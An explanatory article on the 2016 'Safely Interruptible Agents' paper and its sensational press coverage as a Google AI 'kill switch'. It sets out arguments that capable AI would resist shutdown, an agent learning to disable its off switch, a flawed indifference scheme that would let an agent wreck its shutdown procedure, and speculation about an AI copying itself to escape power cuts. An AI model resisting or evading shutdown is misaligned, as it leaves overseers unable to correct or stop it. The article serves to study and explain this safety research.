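# How the 2016 Safe Interruptibility Paper Was Reported as a Google AI "Kill Switch"

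## Off switches, learning agents and AI news before June 2016

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is a theoretical paper on machine learning that appeared in June 2016. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. They studied programs that learn by trial and error, and asked how a human operator could occasionally interrupt one without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Within a week, many news outlets had reported that Google was building a "kill switch" or "big red button" against rogue AI. The paper's abstract mentions a big red button, but the term "kill switch" came from the press.

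### How a learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. For example, the agent could be a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer has given it a score that rises when it picks up dirt. The points it gains at each step are the reward. These points are numbers in a program, and the theory doesn't require the machine to feel anything about them. The cleaner's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move, given what it has observed so far.

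The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Researchers usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 8 points counts for 7.2 if it comes one step later and about 6.5 if it comes two steps later. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

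Suppose the cleaner is at the living-room door. If it stays, it gets 5 points immediately. If it goes into the hallway, it gets nothing on that step and 8 points on the next, when it reaches the kitchen. The trip is therefore worth 7.2 points, and the best policy is to go. The cleaner starts without these figures and has to estimate them by trying both options, which is why learning algorithms make an agent act at random now and then.

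Now suppose that someone afraid of tripping over the machine forces it to stand still in the hallway on half of its trips, and that it collects nothing on those trips. The average hallway trip is then worth 3.6 points, less than the 5 for staying put. Whether the cleaner stops heading for the kitchen depends on its learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including the forced stops, so its estimate for the hallway falls to 3.6 and the cleaner learns to stay in the living room. An off-policy algorithm estimates the value of the best policy, regardless of what the agent does while learning. It learns from the forced stops that standing still in the hallway earns nothing, but its estimate for driving on to the kitchen remains at 8, so the cleaner keeps setting out.

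The example works only because the forced stop counts as the cleaner's own action. If the cleaner drove on and its motor then cut out, the failed trips would lower the estimated value of driving on, which would mislead an off-policy learner too.

The two standard algorithms in Orseau and Armstrong's paper are Sarsa, which learns on-policy, and Q-learning, which learns off-policy. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each situation s. After every step, which yields a reward r and a new situation s′, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

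- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent in s′.
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

*Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that a Q-learning agent has a built-in assumption that it will always take the best action, so it cannot come to expect an interruption. If nobody interferes, both algorithms learn the same best policy under standard conditions, provided that random exploration fades slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. They learn different policies when someone repeatedly overrides the agent's choices.

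### Why an agent might avoid its off switch

A vacuum cleaner can learn to avoid interruptions by staying in the living room, without having any concept of an off switch. An older argument is that much more capable machines would foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it.

In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot to argue that an intelligent system would resist being switched off. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so any action that allows the unplugging rates very badly against the robot's goal, and a robot able to work this out will choose actions that keep the power on. It needs no survival instinct, because self-protection follows from the goal of playing chess. Omohundro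 thought the same reasoning would lead such systems to acquire resources and to protect their goals from change, whatever those goals were. He also had little faith in barriers, because a sufficiently capable system would treat them as another problem to solve.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled listeners who stood up red in the face to object to the argument. Critics told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his logic held only for evolved or emotional creatures. He replied that it holds for anything that tries to accomplish something, apart from odd cases such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. This answers the charge of anthropomorphism fairly well, but does less to settle which real machines the argument covers. An ordinary chess program searches through moves on a board and has no representation of its power cable, and Omohundro's claim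 was about "sufficiently powerful" systems. He concluded that people needed an engineering discipline for designing safe goals, not that they should stop building autonomous machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains the book's basic rule that many kinds of agents are likely to adopt a sub-goal if it raises their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and environments. Self-preservation is the first example. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) responded to the common suggestion that people could simply switch off a machine that misbehaved. He said they might have come to depend on it, as they depend on the internet, which has no obvious off switch.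 He added that the Neanderthals had good reasons to switch off humanity but faced an opponent who could anticipate threats and plan around them. Gallow later used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to study how rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to act, and found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance.

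Orseau and Armstrong cite both Omohundro and Bostrom, and they name two earlier attempts to solve the problem. In 2015 Armstrong proposed giving an agent "compensatory rewards" for what it loses when it is interrupted. A cleaning robot stopped in the hallway would receive the points it could have expected from the kitchen, so the stop would not change its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong describe this as a way to remove the bias caused by a single interruption.

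In "Corrigibility", also from 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues applied the idea to agents that act on a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. They tried to make such an agent indifferent to a future change in its utility function, for instance from "clean the house" to "shut down", by adjusting the numbers so that it would expect to score equally well with or without the change. An agent is corrigible, in the wider sense of the title, if it lets its makers correct it, change it or switch it off.

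Indifference of this kind proved hard to get right. Arbital traces it to an earlier technical report by Armstrong and describes a flaw that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found in that version. The compensation is the gap between what the agent could have achieved by carrying on and what it can achieve after the button press, so it grows when the prospects after the press get worse. If an agent wrecked its own shutdown procedure, the larger compensation would cancel out the damage in its calculations. The agent would therefore give no weight to shutting down properly, and if it could rewrite its own code, it would have no reason to keep the shutdown function.

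### The institutions behind the paper

DeepMind was the best known of the three institutions on the paper's title page. Google had bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). It specialised in reinforcement learning, and in 2015 its Deep Q-Network, which was based on Q-learning, learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen.

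The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had led since 2005, brought together mathematicians, philosophers and scientists to study humanity's long-term prospects. In its announcement of the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) described the work as a collaboration between Oxford academics and DeepMind, and Orseau called it one of the first steps towards AI safety research. Armstrong also had a tie to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under human control. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduces him as a MIRI research associate, and the paper was hosted on MIRI's website.

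Google's name therefore appeared alongside those of two organisations known for taking superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) seriously. A journalist trying to work out what a technical paper meant could easily turn to Bostrom's book.

### AI in the news, January 2015 to June 2016

Journalists already had a settled way of writing about such work. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter on AI. In the institute's notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) summarised the letter's argument that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists Bostrom, the three co-founders of DeepMind and Laurent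 Orseau among the signatories.

The news agency AFP ran a sober headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Other outlets ran less sober ones. The technology site CNET published *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), and BBC News published *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Silicon Republic illustrated *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) with a picture of a Terminator robot.

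Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the BBC headline a falsehood and pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers who helped write the letter they were covering. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to that letter, told the magazine that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". He was more worried about systems that reach a goal in ways their designers had not anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence.

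Much of this complaint was fair. The signatories had asked for more research, and "rein in" suggests the opposite. But the BBC article covered jobs, driverless cars and the hope of eradicating disease before Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, so the distortion was mostly in the headline and the choice of whom to quote. When Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research, the Popular Science writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The alarming headlines exaggerated a concern that some of the people behind the letter did hold.

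Researchers knew that talk of AI often turned to science fiction, and they tried to work around it. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained of "a tendency to assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché" and of people who brought up science fiction in discussions of machine intelligence. In the autumn of 2015, four AI experts briefed politicians in Westminster and admitted only a few journalists because they feared headlines about the Terminator. Mary Wakefield of the Spectator was one of them. In *I, robot. You, unemployed* (Wakefield, 2016), published in January 2016, she wrote that it was hard to see how a reporter could over-hype what she had heard, and that humanity was rolling "unstoppably towards servitude to machines".

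Two learning systems made front-page news in March 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one, which most researchers had expected to take another decade. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day after users had prompted it to post racist abuse.

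In *‘The Robots are Coming!’*, the design historian Paul Atkinson (2017) counted 34 significant articles on AI in the Guardian and the Observer over about 18 months. He found that most writers on the subject mixed admiration with serious concern. He also traced the theme back to the first mainframe computers, citing a 1953 article that warned of an invading "horde of mechanical men".

On the evening of 1 June 2016, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke at the Code Conference in California. Hunter (2016) reported in *Musk Expects an Apple Car by 2020, Fears One Company’s AI Use* that the interviewers asked whether any company's work on AI worried him. Musk said he would not name names, "but there's only one". SiliconANGLE's *The power of AI should “not be concentrated in the hands of a few”* (2016) makes clear that he was talking mainly about power in the hands of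 a few companies, and less about a machine that turns on its makers. Williams (2016), in *Elon Musk Claims That One AI Company In Particular Gives Him Skynet-Tinged Nightmares*, nonetheless invoked the murderous computer network of the Terminator films, and guessed that the unnamed company was Facebook. Fortune (2016) later took it to be Google, and so did Newsweek, which included the remark in its story about Orseau and Armstrong's paper. MIRI had announced that paper on the day Musk spoke.

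## What the paper defined and proved

Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep human interventions during learning from teaching an agent bad habits, a narrower question than how to switch off a dangerous machine. They assumed that the operator had already written a correct reward function, one that scores the task exactly as people want it done. They acknowledged that writing such a function is hard, and mentioned a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, but they did not address that problem in the paper.

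### The robot in the rain

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors.

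The people who took the robot out of the rain accidentally changed its incentives without changing its instructions, because its learning algorithm treats their interventions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong think the interventions should be treated as external to the task. They want the robot either to learn nothing from them or to act as if it will never be interrupted again.

If people bring the robot in every time it rains, it earns more by sorting boxes, and safe interruptibility deliberately gives up that extra reward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as an agent that learns how its environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions, so that its policy would be the best one if the interruptions stopped. The incentive to avoid interruptions could also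 produce worse habits than staying indoors, such as disabling the red button, the example given in the 2016 paper's abstract.

### Interruptions as forced behaviour

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce another bias. They refer readers to a short worked example, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, in which an agent chooses between action a, worth γ/3, and action b, worth γ/2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these come to 0.3 and 0.45, so b is better. Action a leads to a fork where the operator always interrupts on one branch. If the designers delete every episode that took that branch, the estimate for a rests only on the other branch and doubles to 0.6. The agent then chooses a, which is worse and brings more interruptions.

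Armstrong's earlier proposal of compensatory rewards dealt with the bias from a single interruption. For repeated interruptions, the 2016 paper changes the agent's behaviour rather than its observations or rewards. Another policy temporarily picks the agent's actions, and the learning algorithm treats this as if the agent had "decided" to follow that policy. The vacuum cleaner's forced stops worked the same way.

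An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the history of actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the agent should certainly be stopped. It can respond to a signal from the operator's remote control, or to an automatic detector that finds the robot on the edge of a cliff.
- The interruption policy, written πᴵᴺᵀ, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might stop all movement or make the robot step back from the cliff.
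- The bound θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how likely an interruption is to take effect. It can change from one step to the next.

If π is the agent's own policy and h is the history so far, the interrupted policy chooses action a with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h).

Suppose the operator has pressed the button, so that I(h) = 1, and θ is 0.9. On that step the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy with probability 0.1. If nobody has pressed the button, I(h) = 0 and the robot follows its own policy.

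Designers can apply this formula to any policy, as El Mhamdi and colleagues point out, so making an agent interruptible is easy. The difficulty lies in what the agent learns while people are interrupting it. Not just anyone can interrupt the agent, because the designers specify which signals count.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

Armstrong (2016) had described the goal three months before the paper came out, in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*. He distinguished between changing an agent's values and changing its policy. He called an agent corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid or trigger changes to its values, and interruptible if its policy converges to the one that would be best if there were no more interruptions. According to MIRI, interruptibility formalises one part of the broader idea of corrigibility.

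Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that go on learning while people interrupt them. Interruptions can do harm in two ways during learning. They can stop the agent from trying enough actions, and they can give it a different history to learn from, which may lead it to a different policy. The problem is simpler for an agent that has finished learning. If it already has the best policy π* for its environment, it can follow π* whenever nobody is interrupting, and Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 7 that π* is safely interruptible under any interruption scheme.

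The formal definition rests on a thought experiment. Let the agent run with interruptions until step t, and then suppose that the interruptions stop for good. Let Vₜ be the discounted reward that the agent's own policy π would collect from that point on, and let V*ₜ be what the best policy would collect from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is some sequence of bounds θₜ rising to 1 for which

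V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

In words, the interruptions may distort the agent's choices for a time, but the distortion has to disappear in the long run. This is the strong version of the property. The weak version only requires the average gap to vanish:

(1/t) · [(V*₁ − V₁) + (V*₂ − V₂) + … + (V*ₜ − Vₜ)] → 0.

An agent with the weak property may go on making poor choices forever, provided that they become rare enough.

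Both versions describe the agent's behavior in the limit of endless learning, so neither guarantees anything about its first hour or first year. They also compare the two policies from whatever position the agent has reached. A robot that has driven off a cliff can still meet the standard if it acts as well as possible from the bottom. Orseau and Armstrong chose this comparison because in a general environment an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo, and no learning algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid them all.

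### How an agent learns to avoid interruptions

Researchers normally want an agent to collect as much reward as it can under the conditions it actually faces, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 8 that an agent that does this can fail to be safely interruptible. Their proof uses an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5.

In state s1, action b gives the agent a reward of 0.9 and keeps it in s1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state s2, where a gives a reward of 1 again. But the operator may interrupt the agent in s2, forcing it to take action b, which gives no reward there.

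Without interruptions, an agent that always takes a collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. An agent that stays in s1 and always takes b collects 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. The best policy is therefore to take a.

If interruptions in s2 take effect at least half the time, an agent that takes action a still gets 1 on its first step, but it can expect at most 0.5 on its second, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if every later step gave a reward of 1, those steps would add 0.5 after discounting. The total is at most 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying in s1. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay in s1, where nobody interrupts it.

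Since θ has to rise to 1, it eventually passes 0.5. From then on the agent's policy is worth 1.8, while the best uninterrupted policy would be worth 2. The gap of 0.2 never closes, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition. A safely interruptible agent would keep going to s2 and collect less reward while the interruptions continued.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The same environment shows how the learning algorithms differ. Suppose that an agent's table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions. Both states are then worth 2, and the four estimates are:

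- Q(s1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Q(s1, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9
- Q(s2, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Q(s2, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

The agent takes a in s1, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s2, where an interruption forces it to take b. It then updates its estimate for taking a in s1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the new target.

Q-learning computes its target from the best action in s2, which is a. That target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate stays at 2.

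Sarsa uses the forced b as the next action, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The estimate drops to 1.875, below the 1.9 for b, so after a single interruption the agent prefers to stay in s1. Uninterrupted visits to s2 would raise the estimate again, but as θ approaches 1 they become too rare to offset the drop.

Orseau and Armstrong's modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the interruption made the agent take a different one. In s2, that policy is to take a, apart from occasional random exploration, so the target is nearly always 2. If the agent explored on 10% of its steps, choosing between the two actions at random, it would draw b 5% of the time and the average target would be 1.975. Without interruptions, ordinary Sarsa has the same small shortfall, which disappears as exploration fades.

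| Algorithm | Action used for s2 in the update | Target | New estimate for a in s1 | Preferred action in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, a | 2 | 2 | a |
| Sarsa | The forced one, b | 1.5 | 1.875 | b |
| Safe-Sarsa (drawing a) | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 2 | 2 | a |

The general proofs follow the same reasoning. Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions don't appear in the update rule, so the estimates still converge as long as the interruptions let the agent explore enough. If the agent's random exploration also decreases to zero, its own policy becomes the best one, and Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. Safe-Sarsa is too, since its estimates converge to the same values for any θ. Sarsa's estimates converge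 to the value of the interrupted policy, which keeps the agent in s1 in the two-state environment.

These theorems hold only under fairly strict conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, rewards must be bounded, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the cliff. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough for the agent to keep learning, but quickly enough for its estimates to converge. To simplify the proofs, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the decision to interrupt depends only on the agent's current state, though they say most of the results don't need this assumption.

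The paper's abstract credits the result to off-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, classify Safe-Sarsa as on-policy because its updates use actions drawn from the agent's current policy. In their analysis, whether an algorithm is off-policy doesn't determine whether it ignores interruptions. Safe-Sarsa ignores them because its update uses the agent's intended next action, while Sarsa adapts to them because its update uses the action the agent actually took.

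### How often a button press takes effect

The terms θ and I describe what happens after the operator presses the button, and both are part of the agent's program, not its environment. With θ at 0.9 and I at 1, the agent ignores one press in ten. Orseau and Armstrong added a remark to clarify this because readers can easily mistake θ for the probability that somebody presses the button.

The theorems require a button that is designed to fail occasionally so that the robot can still explore. If the operator tried to interrupt the robot every time it reached a certain corridor and the button always worked, the robot would never find out what lies beyond the corridor, and its estimates for the actions that lead there might stay wrong forever.

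The paper gives two schedules for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa. In one of them, the bound depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited its current state:

θ = 1 − c′/√n, with random exploration at a rate of c/√n,

where the designer picks c and c′ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the operator presses the button on every visit and the interruption policy never takes the action that the agent needs to try. The agent can then try that action only if the press fails and it also happens to be exploring. The probability of both is c′/√n times c/√n, or cc′/n, shared among the available actions. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which is enough to ensure that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the failures became rarer much faster, say as 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite and the guarantee would be lost.

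With c′ = 1, this schedule lets 10% of presses fail on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% on the ten-thousandth. The other schedule depends on the total number of steps t and is much slower:

θ = 1 − c′/log(t), with random exploration at a rate of c/log(t).

For a more general agent, the paper uses θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). If log is the natural logarithm and I = 1, the agent would ignore about 14% of presses at step one thousand, 7% at step one million and 5% at step one billion. The figure would fall to 1% after about 10⁴³ steps.

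For Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, the designer can make fewer presses fail by choosing a small c′. With c′ = 0.1, only 0.7% of presses fail at step one million under the slow schedule. However, the agent learns more slowly where people interrupt it most, because it has fewer chances to explore there. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules for groups of agents, note that these schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

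The formula also makes a fresh random draw at every step. If 7% of presses fail and the operator holds the button down for two steps, the chance that the agent ignores both is only about 0.5%. But an agent that is supposed to stand still for a long time would, on average, follow its own policy on about one step in fourteen, which would be poor performance for a real emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong needed θ to stay below 1 for their convergence proofs, and they did not offer these schedules as a hardware specification.

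### The ideal agent and superintelligence

Q-learning and Sarsa need a small, well-behaved environment, so Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether safe interruptibility was possible for an agent that can learn to act well almost anywhere. The best-known theoretical agent of this kind is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It assigns a prior probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, updates those probabilities as it makes observations, and plans accordingly. No computer could run AIXI. It was unsuitable for the proof because it doesn't explore enough to reach even the weak kind of optimality.

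*Safely Interruptible Agents* then considers another agent, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter had described in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The agent has a numbered list of all the computable deterministic environments, in which the same action after the same history always has the same result. It finds the first environment on the list that agrees with everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. If a prediction is wrong, it crosses the environment off and moves down the list. From time to time it also acts at random for a while, in case the world differs from its current model in a way it hasn't noticed.

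Orseau and Armstrong changed this agent in two ways. They kept its policy fixed between periods of exploration, mostly to simplify a proof, and they made it explore more often. The original exploration rate would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log(t)), which they call "unsatisfyingly slow". On that schedule the agent would still ignore about 38% of presses at step one million, compared with 7% on the one they adopted. Armstrong's table of results from March 2016 still gave the slower schedule.

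With these changes, Theorem 18 states that the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The proof has three main steps:

1. The true environment is somewhere on the list, and no observation can ever rule it out. The agent can therefore move down the list only a finite number of times before it settles on one model for good.
2. Exploration becomes rare enough that the agent follows the best policy for this model almost all the time.
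3. Suppose that this policy kept falling short of the best policy for the true environment. Then a long enough stretch of the right actions would expose the model as wrong. The agent explores at random infinitely often, and some of those periods escape interruption, so sooner or later it would try exactly those actions and discard the model. This contradicts the first step, so the policy can't keep falling short.

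Weak optimality is the most anyone could have proved here. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, no agent can meet the strong standard in all of these environments under any reasonable form of discounting, and no computable agent can meet even the weak one. The theorem therefore describes an agent that nobody can build, acting in deterministic environments.

In their introduction, Orseau and Armstrong connect this result to Omohundro's and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent might resist a shutdown because it would lose reward. They offer the theorem as a counterexample, since even this ideal agent "will not try to prevent a human operator" from repeatedly forcing it into a worse policy. The theorem refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable learner must resist shutdown, but the concern is much broader than that claim. The interruptions act only on the agent's choice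 of action, and the environments it considers describe what follows from an action but not how the agent came to take it. The agent therefore cannot represent the override as something that could reduce its reward. The theorem gives no assurance about a machine that could model its own program and notice the mechanism that overrides it.

### What the paper left open

Orseau and Armstrong's paper passed peer review for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and fills ten pages of its proceedings. It contains definitions, theorems, proofs and two small diagrams, but no experiments. Orseau and Armstrong did not build a button or test one on a robot. The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Orseau co-authored, provided a simple test by including an off switch in a set of small simulated worlds.

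The conclusion suggests a few uses for safe interruptibility. An operator could take control of a robot that is misbehaving and might cause irreversible harm, or get it out of a delicate situation. The operator could also temporarily use the robot for a task that it never learned and wouldn't normally be rewarded for.

Orseau and Armstrong then list open questions, including whether every learning algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. They had doubts about policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly instead of working out the value of each action. Some of these methods test many versions of a policy and keep the ones that collect the most reward. Interruptions reduce that reward, so policies that avoid them tend to be kept. Langlois and Everitt later tested one such method, an evolution strategy, in Leike and colleagues' off-switch world, and the agent learned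 to disable the switch. They also generalised the 2016 framework to cover other changes to an agent's actions, such as damage to a robot's motors. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses their model as its closest formal reference for interruptions to a drone's navigation.

Another open question is whether θ could rise to 1 more quickly without losing the guarantee that the agent learns the best policy.

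The paper also considers interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown for an hour every night at 2 a.m. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption will ever come, so it might start a delicate job at 1:59. People would want it to accept a scheduled shutdown and also prepare for it, for example by finishing or securing its work. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might require "a completely different solution".

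## How the story spread in June 2016

### The two announcements

MIRI published its notice of the paper on Wednesday 1 June 2016. It reprinted the abstract, including the sentence about pressing the big red button, and presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility. MIRI explained that corrigibility matters for superintelligent systems because they might resist programmers' attempts to correct mistaken goals. The notice gave no practical examples, such as robots, so a reporter who started there would have read about superintelligence before any existing machine.

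The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement was more matter-of-fact. One example was a Mars rover trained on Earth. When the rover strays out of bounds, engineers shut it down, carry it back to the start and restart it. Nobody can do that on Mars, so they don't want the rover to learn to expect it. Another example was an automated delivery vehicle that its makers don't yet fully trust, and that shouldn't learn to behave differently when somebody is watching. The announcement also mentioned agents whose behaviour needs continual adjustment. It referred to an emergency "off" mechanism but didn't use the terms "kill switch" or "big red button", and it named a colleague who could arrange interviews.

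This announcement is undated. It was online by 12 June, when MIRI (2016) linked to it in a newsletter, but reporters may not have had it when the first stories appeared on 3 June. In any case, it had little influence on the stories. None of the eleven in the table below mentions the rover or the delivery vehicle, and ten quote at least part of the abstract's sentence about the big red button.

### Business Insider and the first wave

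The news site Business Insider ran the story on Friday 3 June. Business Insider India's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) is time-stamped 16:27 Indian time, just before noon in London. According to the full headline, people can use the button to interrupt artificial intelligence "and stop it from causing harm".

Under that headline, Business Insider India quoted the abstract and the conclusion at length. It reported the results for Q-learning and Sarsa, along with the authors' doubt about other algorithms. It credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others", although there were only two authors. Neither was available for an interview at that point. The article then included a long quotation from a talk Nick Bostrom had given at Oxford about machines becoming superintelligent soon after they reach the human level.

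Three other sites named Business Insider as their source. The closest to the original was Li's *Google DeepMind has developed a ‘big red button’*, a short item on 9to5Google, which covers Google's products. It kept the point about Q-learning and the doubt about other algorithms.

The financial news site Benzinga left both out. Its article, *Google Is Developing A 'Big Red Button' For Its AI Technology*, opens with Skynet from the Terminator films and suggests that the military failed to deactivate it because there was no big red button. Business Insider had guessed that DeepMind would probably use some of the findings in its later work, but Benzinga stated as fact that Google had developed the button "for use in its next-generation technology".

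The technology site Engadget was the third outlet. The electronics supplier DFRobot reposted Engadget's story on 6 June, and the repost, *Google is Working on a Kill Switch to Prevent an AI Uprising* (2016), still carries the credit "via Business Insider". Business Insider used the phrases "big red button" and "pull the plug", while Engadget used "kill switch" and "robocalypse". The Engadget writer had clearly looked at the paper as well, because the story includes the example of the warehouse robot in the rain and the authors' doubts about policy search, neither of which is in Business Insider's version.

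TechRadar then used Engadget's story as the source for its own, *Don't panic*, which credits Engadget at the end. TechRadar jokes that the switch would let people turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get" and stop a robot army marching on the world's capitals. It also reports that interruptions a machine can anticipate may be harder to impose, a point from the paper's closing pages that most of the other stories left out.

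Meanwhile, Business Insider had heard from the authors and updated its article. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, republished the updated version with a photograph of a running humanoid robot and the headline "What if robots decide they want to take control?" The republished version still contained the error about "several others". The Forum lets other sites republish its articles free for non-commercial use, so its copy could spread further. That month it also ran a separate article, *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which begins with science fiction about robots rising up.

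A shorter chain began with *Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI Kill Switch*, an article on the computer hardware site HotHardware. The article draws on the paper's abstract and says that the researchers "are developing a proverbial kill switch of sorts for AI". On 5 June a reader submitted it to Slashdot, a site where people post and discuss technology news. Slashdot's *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch* quotes that sentence without the words "of sorts". It also omits the word "reinforcement" from the start of the abstract, which left readers with no hint of the kind of learning the paper was about.

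Slashdot's readers wrote 209 comments, many of them jokes about Skynet and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Some suggested that Google only needed a circuit breaker. Others replied that a program with internet access could copy itself to rented servers before anyone cut the power. "Safely Interruptible Agents" addressed the narrower question of how to keep a learning system from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. One commenter complained that everybody was confusing AI with artificial consciousness, and said that the basic controls of a learning system could be kept separate from the part that learns.

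The Verge quoted the paper directly rather than copying another outlet, though its 3 June story, Nick Statt's *Researchers want a ‘big red button’*, dates the study to 2014. Statt, who had also written CNET's story about the 2015 open letter, ended with Musk's remark at the Code Conference earlier that week and named Google as the company that worried Musk.

Gizmodo Australia joked that a misbehaving robot might kill all humans, but said the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic" and keeps to simple examples such as robots in a factory. It added that 99 per cent of people would never understand the mathematics.

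Other articles strayed further from the paper. Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016), published on 4 June, still qualified the term as "a kill switch of sorts". Two days later, ShortList's *Google is developing a 'kill switch' for rogue robots* (2016) said the DeepMind team was so concerned about machines taking over the world that it was adding an emergency stop button. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* said the button would keep any AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over the human race, which describes a limit on intelligence rather than an off switch.

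Popular Science, which had criticised other outlets in January 2015 for frightening people about AI, ran the story under the headline *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I.* A line below it described Bostrom as an "A.I. doomsayer".

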